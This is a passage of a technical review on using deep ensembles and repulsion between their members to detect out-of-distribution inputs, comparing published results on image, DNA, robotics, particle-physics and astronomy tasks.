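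Choosing repulsion samples by NLL would also have misled Steger and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, every source of samples raised the NLL of their heads, so they would have rejected every source, including the CIFAR-100 photographs that improved detection most.

Tuning on a known OOD dataset instead hides the problem. If researchers had chosen the samples for Steger and colleagues' ResNet-18 by how well it detected noise, they would have picked noise, which made detection of every other kind of input worse.

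Chance adds to the apparent gain. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, but the AUROC on house numbers varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as it did for Steger and colleagues' larger network without repulsion. With one run per setting, the best would typically score 4.7 points above average. Testing the winning ensemble on more house numbers could confirm the gain, because that particular ensemble is better at detecting them. Retraining with the same setting would show that the setting had no advantage.

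A fairer method is to make several kinds of artificial samples, use only some kinds for repulsion, and choose the settings by how well the ensemble detects the rest. The final test would use real novel inputs that played no part in any choice. This method would penalise an ensemble that had learned only to recognise noise. But the settings would still depend on how well disagreement carries over between kinds of samples the researchers thought of, and the inputs the ensemble meets in use may resemble none of them.

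## Does the repulsion do the work, and can one do without the samples?

When an ensemble trained with repulsion on artificial outliers detects novel images better than an ordinary ensemble, the improvement may come from seeing outliers during training rather than from the repulsion. Even a single network can learn from such outliers.

To separate the two effects, researchers could train four ensembles with the same networks, training data and outliers:

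| Loss on the outliers | Without repulsion | With repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | Ordinary ensemble | Repulsion alone |
| Entropy term, which rewards unsure predictions | Outlier exposure alone | Both |

The bottom row would show how much repulsion adds for someone who already trains on outliers. The top row can't show this because AUROC can't exceed 100%. If outlier exposure alone reached 99%, repulsion could add at most one point, however much it helped by itself.

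The entropy term in this experiment should act on each member's own prediction. If it acted on the averaged prediction, two members giving (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would maximize the entropy, because their average is (0.5, 0.5). Members could then raise the entropy by disagreeing, even if each one was confident, and the two effects would be mixed again.

Smerkous and colleagues never trained an ensemble with just one of the two terms on the outliers, and Steger and colleagues used only the repulsion term. The rest of the evidence has to come from single networks.

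### Outlier exposure without an ensemble

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and trained it for ten more epochs with an extra loss on outliers. With K classes, the loss for one outlier is

−(1/K) Σ log p(c)

For ten classes, the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the prediction is 2.30 if every class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from a huge collection of small web images, from which the researchers had removed the CIFAR images. Training with outliers raised the average AUROC over their test sets from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, and from 64.9% to 92.2% for TinyImageNet.

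The results on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the training data, allow a rough comparison with repulsion:

| Study | Loss on the outliers | Model | Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steger and colleagues | Repulsion | Ten heads on a frozen network | CIFAR-100 | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Outlier exposure | One network | Varied web images | 91.8% | 98.4% |
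| Smerkous and colleagues | Both | Five networks | Drawn patterns, broken images | 96.2% | 99.9% |

So repulsion can improve detection without an entropy term, but a large improvement doesn't require repulsion, or even an ensemble. We can't rank the methods from the table because the outliers and uncertainty scores differ, and only Steger and colleagues kept the features fixed.

Another result from Smerkous and colleagues suggests that little of their gain came from diversity on familiar images. Repelling the members' features on training images roughly halved the similarity of those features (average CKA fell from 0.955 to 0.479) but accounted for only a small part of the gain on house numbers.

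In a test with ten smaller networks, mutual information detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.6%, so the members must have disagreed more on house numbers than on familiar images. But members can also disagree because some learned an entropy term better than others. If one member gives each of ten classes 10% on a house number and another gives 99% to one class, their mutual information is 0.50 nats, even without repulsion.

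### Real outliers and generated ones

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared real outliers with images from an earlier method, which trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. On CIFAR-10, the GAN images raised the average AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real, varied images raised it to 97.2%. When the detector was set to catch 95% of novel images, the share of familiar images it wrongly flagged rose from 32.3% to 37.3% with the GAN images, then fell to 11.8% after the further training on real images.

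The variety of the outliers mattered as well as their realism. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, exposing the classifier to outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes worked clearly better than using ten classes, but going beyond 30 hardly helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved when its outliers came from the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Generators have become much better since 2018, and the gap between generated and real outliers has narrowed. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, images from well-chosen stages of a diffusion model's training produced almost as much ensemble diversity as real images. In Abbas and colleagues' text experiments, outliers written by a language model matched real ones on far OOD text but fell short in the hardest near OOD tests. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence against that GAN but weaker evidence against generated outliers in general.

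### Disagreement in ordinary ensembles

Even ordinary ensembles detect novel inputs better than single networks, and a common explanation is that the members disagree on those inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this explanation with five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They used nine sets of novel images, including wildlife photographs, medical images and noise.

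| Model | Score | AUROC, average of nine sets | AUROC, wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Entropy | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| One network | Energy | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| Ensemble | Predictive entropy | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble | Members' average entropy | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Ensemble | Mutual information | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Ensemble | Members' average energy | 90.2% | 92.4% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network. The members' average entropy did about as well as predictive entropy, even though only predictive entropy includes disagreement between members.

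One reason is that members can't disagree much when all their predictions are uncertain. With two classes, predictive entropy can't exceed 0.693 nats, so if the members' average entropy is 0.6, their mutual information is at most 0.093. Novel images often produced high entropy in every member, which kept mutual information low on the images it was supposed to flag. At a given average entropy, the members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on most novel ones, much as Abe and colleagues found with shifted images.

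Xia and Bouganis suggest that an ensemble works better because it averages several detectors that make different mistakes. Suppose two members each give a familiar image an entropy of 0.5. The first gives one novel image 0.4 and the second gives it 1.0, while for another novel image the scores are reversed. Each member alone ranks one novel image as more familiar than the familiar one, but both novel images average 0.7, so the ensemble ranks them correctly. If they are right, averaging a better score should also give a better detector, as it did with energy.

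These members weren't trained to disagree, so the experiment doesn't rule out that repulsion could make disagreement useful. Mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O, a set of novel images chosen because a trained network was confident about them. This exception supports the idea, because repulsion is supposed to expose confident mistakes. However, an entropy term works against repulsion here by making the members unsure.

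*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023), a later paper, uses saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image affects a prediction, to train members to rely on different features. It reports better accuracy and detection on ImageNet without artificial outliers, then adds outliers as an extension. Detection could also have improved because the members made more varied mistakes, so this result is compatible with Xia and Bouganis's explanation.

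### Separating the members' features

The covariance last-layer ensemble of Gillis, Spadon and colleagues seeks diversity using only familiar images. Each of 32 heads on a frozen network gets a small extra layer, whose D outputs feed the head's class scores. For a batch of N images, the program joins the extra-layer outputs of all K heads into one table Z, subtracts each column's average, and adds this penalty to the classification loss:

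(1/KD) · ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

Here ZᵀZ/N is the covariance matrix of the outputs, I is the identity matrix, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero if every output has variance 1 and no two are correlated. For two heads that each have one output with variance 1, the penalty is 1 if the outputs are perfectly correlated and 0.25 if their correlation is 0.5.

The labels determine what the heads should predict but not which features they should use, so this penalty conflicts less with the classification loss than repulsion between predictions does. The method replaces the artificial samples with the assumption that heads relying on different features of familiar images will disagree on novel ones.

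In this table, all networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC uses mutual information.

| Network | Heads | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Extra layer, no penalty | 72.5% | 75.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights forced apart | 84.3% | 89.2% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Covariance penalty | 85.8% | 91.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Extra layer, no penalty | 87.0% | 89.9% | 3.2% |
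| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Weights forced apart | 87.8% | 92.2% | 2.9% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Covariance penalty | 88.1% | 94.6% | 3.4% |

The penalty improved far OOD detection on both networks, and the extra layer alone can't explain this. On the Wide-ResNet, the difference in near OOD detection was within the noise.

A small, weaker network (81% accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes) gave the opposite result for detection. The penalty made the ten heads' predictions on familiar images vary about 170 times more than forcing their weights apart did. The ECE fell from 13.5% to 9.0%, but the AUROC also fell, from 64.4% to 59.1% on near OOD images and from 67.9% to 60.5% on far ones. More disagreement is therefore not enough to improve detection, because the features also have to make novel images look different from familiar ones.

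Detection also depends on the penalty's weight. On the ResNet-18, detection was best at a weight of about 0.5, while a weight of 4 lowered the AUROC to 76.5% on near OOD images and 83.3% on far ones. Finding the best weight for detection requires testing on novel images, so a method that trains without outliers may still need some for tuning.

Gillis and colleagues also tested simpler detectors on the same ResNet-18. The network's highest class probability, used without an ensemble, reached 85.9% on near OOD images and 90.9% on far ones, practically the same as the covariance ensemble. This later result is consistent with Xia and Bouganis's doubts about disagreement, here in an ensemble whose members were trained to differ.

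### Letting the weights spread

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, object that artificial samples can't prepare an ensemble for every novel input. They blame overconfidence partly on weight decay and small starting weights, which exclude many networks that would fit the training data equally well. Their method, MaxWEnt, replaces each weight with a probability distribution centred on a trained network's weight, and minimises

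average training loss − λ · entropy of the weight distribution

A wider distribution has higher entropy, so each weight spreads out until the extra training loss outweighs the entropy reward. Predictions then come from several networks drawn from this distribution.

A single weight in a linear layer shows the effect. Suppose its standard deviation is σ and it multiplies an activation whose typical size on training data is a. With squared error, the spread adds σ²a² to the loss, while the entropy grows as log σ. The best value is

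σ = √(λ/2) / a

With λ = 0.02, a unit with a typical activation of 1 gets a weight spread of 0.1, and a nearly silent unit with an activation of 0.01 gets a spread of 10. On familiar inputs, each unit contributes a spread of 0.1 to the prediction. If a novel input raises the nearly silent unit's activation to 1, the predictions spread by 10.

MaxWEnt thus assumes that novel inputs activate units, or combinations of units, that the training data barely activate. A house number that activates the same units as a photograph of a truck would cause no extra disagreement. De Mathelin and colleagues report that MaxWEnt ranked among the top three methods in every configuration of a benchmark with more than thirty competing methods.

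The same group's Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE) use a similar idea with separate networks. Each member's weights grow as long as its training loss stays below a threshold. This again relies on the assumption that large weights will have little effect on familiar inputs but a large effect elsewhere.

### Measuring how unusual the features are

A detector can also do without disagreement altogether. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), which introduced Dirty-MNIST, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features in a single trained network. The density of a new input's features z is

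p(z) = Σ π(c) · N(z; μ(c), Σ(c))

where π(c) is the share of class c in the training data, and μ(c) and Σ(c) are the mean and covariance of its features. A low density marks the input as novel. An ambiguous digit can still get a high density, because the training data contain many like it, so the detector avoids a common confusion in predictive entropy.

Smerkous and colleagues compared DDU with their ensembles, which they scored by predictive entropy:

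| Familiar and novel images | DDU | Plain ensemble | Feature repulsion on training images | Repulsion and entropy term with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST and clothing | 94.2% | 86.1% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 97.9% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.9% |

Without outliers, a single network with DDU did about as well as a repulsive ensemble on Dirty-MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. With outliers, the ensemble did better on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, DDU used a larger network than the ensemble's members and took 13 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 9 for the whole ensemble.

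DDU assumes that novel inputs land in parts of feature space where familiar ones are rare, so it fails under feature collapse. A simpler detector with the same weakness measures an input's distance to the nearest training examples in feature space. It gave the best results in the comparison by Gillis and colleagues, with an AUROC of 88.7% on near OOD images and 93.4% on far ones, but it has to store the features of the whole training set.

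### Perturbing a finished network

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, turns one trained network into an ensemble without training it again:

1. Add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Run familiar images through the changed layer.
3. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs on these images stay close to the original ones.
4. Repeat with new random changes for each member.

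Suppose two features, A and B, have equal values on every familiar image. If a random change adds 0.2 × A to a unit, the next layer can cancel it by subtracting 0.2 × B. On a novel image with A = 1 and B = 0, the correction subtracts nothing, so a change of 0.2 remains. Other ensemble members have different random changes, so the members disagree on that image. The method therefore assumes that novel images break regularities that hold among familiar ones. If an image from a new source keeps those regularities, the correction still works and the members agree.

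On CIFAR-10, this ensemble reached an average AUROC of 91.6% on near OOD images and 95.1% on far ones. Five separately trained networks reached 91.1% and 94.6%, but their accuracy was a point higher, at 96.6%. Quint used only familiar images to choose the settings, which avoids the tuning problem. Making the ensemble took at most about 100 seconds after 8,010 seconds of ordinary training. Prediction takes as much computation as with any other ensemble of the same size.

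The method also worked on a much larger network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, though less impressively:

| Detector | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, one network | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| Random changes without correction | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| Random changes with correction | 76.5% | 87.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one network | 78.8% | 92.6% |

Random changes alone made detection worse than with the original network, so the correction is essential. But the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, beat the ensemble on both kinds of image. The ensemble's ECE was 5.4%, against 9.1% for the original network. Quint also applied temperature scaling to the ensemble, which may explain some of the improvement.

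### Where the samples still help

Artificial samples show no clear advantage on near OOD images. Steger and colleagues' heads on a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-100 as the repulsion samples, had an average AUROC of 91.4% on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Quint's ensemble averaged 91.6% on the same datasets without any repulsion samples, even though Steger and colleagues had the advantage of testing on the dataset that supplied theirs. The base networks differed, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

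Artificial samples help most clearly when the novel inputs have something in common with outliers that are easy to obtain. In Smerkous and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, adding drawn patterns and broken images, along with the entropy term, raised the AUROC on textures by 20 points over feature repulsion on training images. Poorly chosen samples, such as the house numbers and noise that Steger and colleagues used, can give worse results than repulsion on training images.

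Samples can also change what the network represents, if the whole network trains on them. DDU, the covariance ensemble and Quint's method all start from a network that has learned only to separate familiar classes, so feature collapse limits all three. Training on outliers could make the network keep differences it would otherwise discard, but only if some of the outliers can't be recognized without them.

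## What happens outside image classification?

Some kinds of input are easier to cover than photographs, which nobody could list in full. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight bases, for example, and a simulator can make a robot exactly one kilogram heavier. In these cases, researchers can draw repulsion samples directly from the range of possible inputs. The gains so far have been mostly modest, and in two recent studies from physics and astronomy, repulsive ensembles did little or no better than plain ones.

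### Sampling the whole input space

Uniform sampling is easiest with a single input variable. In one such toy problem, Jain and colleagues fitted a wavy curve to training points that covered only two short stretches. Plain ensembles were too confident in a region without data, even with 120 networks. An ensemble of four networks trained with MOD, which rewards disagreement at uniformly random inputs, was uncertain there and stayed accurate near the data. Rewarding disagreement more strongly made the ensemble uncertain everywhere.

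They then tested MOD on 38 datasets of protein–DNA binding. Each dataset covers one transcription factor, a protein that controls genes by attaching to DNA, and records how strongly that protein binds to every eight-base sequence. A sequence and its reverse complement (the same stretch read from the opposite strand) count as one input, so there are about 32,000 inputs. For each protein, four small networks learned from 300 sequences. The novel inputs were either the 10% of sequences that bind most strongly or those with more than 80% G or C bases.

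Using random sequences as repulsion samples comes close to the ideal that can't be reached for photographs, because the samples include the novel inputs themselves. One random sequence in ten is among the strongest binders, and about one in 28 has at least seven G or C bases. Training never uses the measured binding strength of these sequences, but it can push the ensemble members apart on them.

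The table gives the NLL on novel inputs, with the age-prediction photographs for comparison. In regression, the NLL can be negative because it uses probability densities, which can exceed 1. Adversarial training, which involves no repulsion, adds slightly altered training inputs that raise the loss and keeps their original labels.

| Novel inputs | Plain ensemble | Adversarial training | Repulsion on training data | Repulsion on uniform samples | Matched uncertainty |
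|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, strongest binders | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.715 | 0.16 |
| DNA, mostly G and C | −0.694 | −0.701 | −0.695 | −0.701 | −0.71 |
| Photographs, oldest people | 1.310 | 1.235 | 1.263 | 1.129 | 0.47 |

The last column is a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. If errors follow a bell curve and the ensemble predicts their typical size correctly, the NLL is about log(RMSE) + 1.42, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. The plain ensemble's RMSE on the oldest people was 0.388, which gives an NLL of 0.47. Its actual NLL was much higher, at 1.310, so it was badly overconfident. It was also overconfident on the strongest binders, but hardly at all on the sequences rich in G and C, so repulsion had almost no overconfidence to correct there.

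Uniform sampling removed about 22% of the excess NLL on photographs but only 6% on the strongest binders, even though it covers the input space of photographs far less well than that of DNA. One possible reason is that widening an overconfident ensemble's predictions helps wherever the samples lie. The choice of repulsion strength may also have limited the gain on DNA. Jain and colleagues chose it by the NLL on validation data from the familiar range, where extra caution about strong binders could not improve the score.

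Jain and colleagues also checked calibration directly. In regression, 90% of true values should fall inside an ensemble's 90% intervals. MOD improved calibration on two DNA datasets and two others, but they chose these four because the plain ensemble was overconfident on them, so the plots don't show MOD's average effect.

Another test used nine small tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. The novel inputs were the 5% of rows with the highest target values. MOD lowered the NLL on six of the nine datasets, but negative correlation learning, which pushes members apart on the training data, had a lower NLL than MOD on five. About 70% of MOD's total net improvement came from the Boston house-price data, which have 13 input variables. The NLL there fell from 1.59 to 0.57. On the power-plant data, which have four input variables, the fewest of the nine, MOD raised the NLL from −1.73 to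 −1.64. So there is no clear sign that uniform sampling works better in small or discrete input spaces.

### Using disagreement to choose experiments

Disagreement can also guide a search. Suppose a laboratory wants the DNA sequence that binds most strongly to a protein but can measure only a few hundred. Bayesian optimisation measures some sequences, trains a model on the results and lets the model choose the next batch. Jain and colleagues ranked the candidates by

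average prediction + standard deviation of the members' predictions

If sequence A has a predicted strength of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it scores 0.75. Sequence B, with 0.60 and 0.20, scores 0.80, so the laboratory measures B first. If the members happened to agree on B, with a standard deviation of 0.02, B would score 0.62 and the laboratory might never test it.

Each search started with 200 measured sequences, none among the strongest 10%, and added ten more in each of 30 rounds. After 20 searches per protein, MOD came closer to the best sequence than the plain ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins. It beat negative correlation learning for only 20, and its own variant that repels on training data for 19. Combined significance tests still favoured MOD over both, which can happen when it wins clearly on some proteins and loses narrowly on others. Repulsion seems to help the search,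 but the advantage of sampling the whole input space over using the training data is less consistent.

### Changing the simulator instead of the input

Danesh and colleagues adapted DENN's repulsion to robots that learn in simulation. They replaced DENN's noisy training inputs with altered physics, and the ensemble members, called critics, no longer need a separately trained reference network.

A critic Q estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. Suppose the robot receives reward r, reaches state s′ and takes action a′ there. The first estimate should then equal r plus the slightly discounted value of what follows. The mismatch is

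e = Q(s, a) − [r + 0.99 · Q(s′, a′)]

On data from the ordinary simulator, each critic minimises e². On data from the altered simulator, it minimises

λ · exp(−e² / 2δ²)

which is largest when e is zero. The critics therefore learn to make consistent estimates under familiar physics and inconsistent ones under altered physics. The expression in square brackets does the job of DENN's reference.

Danesh and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so a mismatch of 0.03 removes 99% of the penalty. They adjust λ to keep the repulsion term near 10% of the total loss. As in DENN, this term does not compare the members with one another, so they disagree only if different random starts lead them to different errors.

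DENN's noise level corresponds to a physical range in a simulator, such as kilograms of added weight. Danesh and colleagues widen this range until the critics' disagreement on data from the robot's future environment falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using 100 runs under familiar conditions, so that about 95% of those runs should fall below it.

Researchers tested the method on a four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They first trained a new controller with between −1 and +1 kg of added weight. It walked stably in simulation but failed the check, because ten runs of the real robot under a safe default controller produced disagreement above the threshold. The researchers then widened the range to ±3 kg, still narrower than the simulator's default of ±5 kg, and trained for another 1,000 steps. All the disagreement values then fell below the updated threshold. The retrained controller completed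 every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, and also carried a 3 kg load.

These trials show that the approved controller worked, but they don't show whether the rejected one would have failed. In tests on a simulated robot called Ant, however, Danesh and colleagues ran every controller, whether or not it had passed. Over three stages of training, disagreement fell as the robot's rewards rose. Further training could have caused both changes, so this is only moderate evidence that disagreement predicts failure.

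On Ant, the repelled critics distinguished familiar from novel robot weights at every stage as the familiar range grew to ten times the normal weight. Critics trained with the same basic algorithm but without repulsion did worse. EDAC, which makes critics' gradients differ, distinguished the weights well after one round of further training but rarely after the next.

The method alters only one physical property at a time, so it may miss combinations such as a heavy robot on a slippery floor. Critics can also agree by coincidence under conditions absent from their training data, so low disagreement doesn't prove that an environment is familiar. A robotics team can at least collect a little data from the new environment before relying on the robot there, which users of an image classifier often can't do because they don't know where the next novel image will come from.

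### Particle collisions

Particle physicists use neural networks as fast substitutes for slow calculations. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles to predict squared amplitudes, which determine how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. They used 1.1 million simulated collisions in which two gluons turn into two photons and a gluon.

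The energies and momenta of the five particles make up 20 numbers, but conservation laws, the particles' zero masses and the direction of the beams leave only seven free to vary. Drawing all 20 uniformly at random would almost never produce a possible collision. A simulator can generate valid inputs, and because repulsion samples need no labels, nobody would have to run the slow amplitude calculation for them. Bahl and colleagues' kernel compares the members' predictions on the training batches instead of on such samples.

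They varied the strength of the repulsion from zero to ten times the standard value, and the amount of training data from 1.2% to 80% of the collisions. The strength affected the size of the stated uncertainties when training sets were small, but had no visible effect on them above about 100,000 collisions. A weaker effect on large datasets is expected, because their loss divides the repulsion by the number of training examples, as the Bayesian derivation requires when the training loss is an average. Across all training-set sizes, the average prediction error varied least from run to run without repulsion. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a repulsive ensemble to a plain one.

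To check calibration, Bahl and colleagues use pulls:

pull = (prediction − true value) / stated uncertainty

If the prediction is 10.2, the true value is 10.0 and the stated uncertainty is 0.1, the pull is 2. With well-calibrated uncertainties, pulls follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so about 5% of them lie beyond ±2. Checking this requires known true values, which simulated data provide.

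The pulls showed that averaging can make an ensemble overestimate its error. Each network also predicts the size of its own error. If 128 networks made independent errors of size 1, the error of their average would be only about 0.09, but the average of their predicted errors would still be 1. Averaging can make classifiers underconfident in a similar way. Bahl and colleagues corrected most of the overestimate by training another network to predict the error of the averaged prediction.

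Adding members stopped improving accuracy at a relative error of about 0.00005, because the remaining error was common to all of them. The problem was worse in small networks, which predicted too high a value for about 55% of collisions, as did the ensemble average. Haußmann and colleagues call this shared error model bias and distinguish it from training variability, which comes from random starts and imperfect optimisation. Averaging more members reduces training variability but not a bias they all share, and their disagreement doesn't reveal that bias.

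In a test closer to OOD detection, Bahl and colleagues removed every training collision in which the three outgoing particles had a combined mass between 160 and 240 GeV. The repulsive ensemble's disagreement rose inside this gap and returned to its normal level outside it. A Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights, became less certain at all masses. The repulsive ensemble's uncertainty was too high in the gap, where its predictions stayed accurate because the amplitude changes little. The test didn't include a plain ensemble, so it doesn't show whether repulsion caused the local rise in disagreement. Valid collisions from inside the gap would be natural repulsion samples for a follow-up.

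### Telescope detections

Astronomers look for exploding stars by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one. Most of what remains is spurious, caused by misaligned images, cosmic rays or faulty pixels. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell real events from spurious ones. This is still image classification, but half of the training data comes from physics.

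The researchers added artificial supernovae to telescope images, most of them near a galaxy and with a brightness related to that galaxy's. The detection software found 51,550 of them, which served as examples of real events. The 43,607 detections from the unaltered survey served as examples of spurious detections, although a few were real. The artificial supernovae are therefore labelled training data rather than stand-ins for unknown inputs.

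Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared a plain ensemble of 50 networks with one of 50 networks whose predictions repelled each other. They tested both on 4,820 detections from objects they labelled by hand. The last column gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and signal-to-noise ratio. This correlation should be negative, because faint detections are harder to classify.

| Method | NLL | ECE | Correlation with signal-to-noise |
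|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.453 | 6.33% | – |
| One network with dropout | 0.334 | 4.05% | −0.239 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.314 | 5.35% | −0.290 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 0.308 | 5.11% | −0.271 |
| Two co-taught networks with dropout | 0.292 | 3.75% | −0.296 |

Repulsion slightly improved the NLL and the ECE, but the ensemble's disagreement followed the difficulty of the images less closely. Its uncertainty also rose less clearly for supernovae seen long before or after their peak, with a correlation of 0.198 compared with 0.221 for the plain ensemble. The table has no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance.

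The best method combined co-teaching with dropout and needed only two networks. Each network selects the training examples that seem correctly labelled and passes them to the other. Dropout then produces several predictions from each network. Co-teaching protects against real events mislabelled as spurious, so the better scores may come partly from cleaner training data rather than better uncertainty estimates.

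Artificial stars could also serve as repulsion samples, for instance with colours or positions that the training set lacks. But a new kind of real event should still be classified as real. The networks recognised other changing objects about as well as supernovae, even though their artificial examples were all supernova-like. Pushing ensemble members apart on such objects might undo this. New kinds of spurious detection would make more useful samples, but they are much harder to produce because, as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues note, they vary widely, differ between surveys and are difficult to model realistically.
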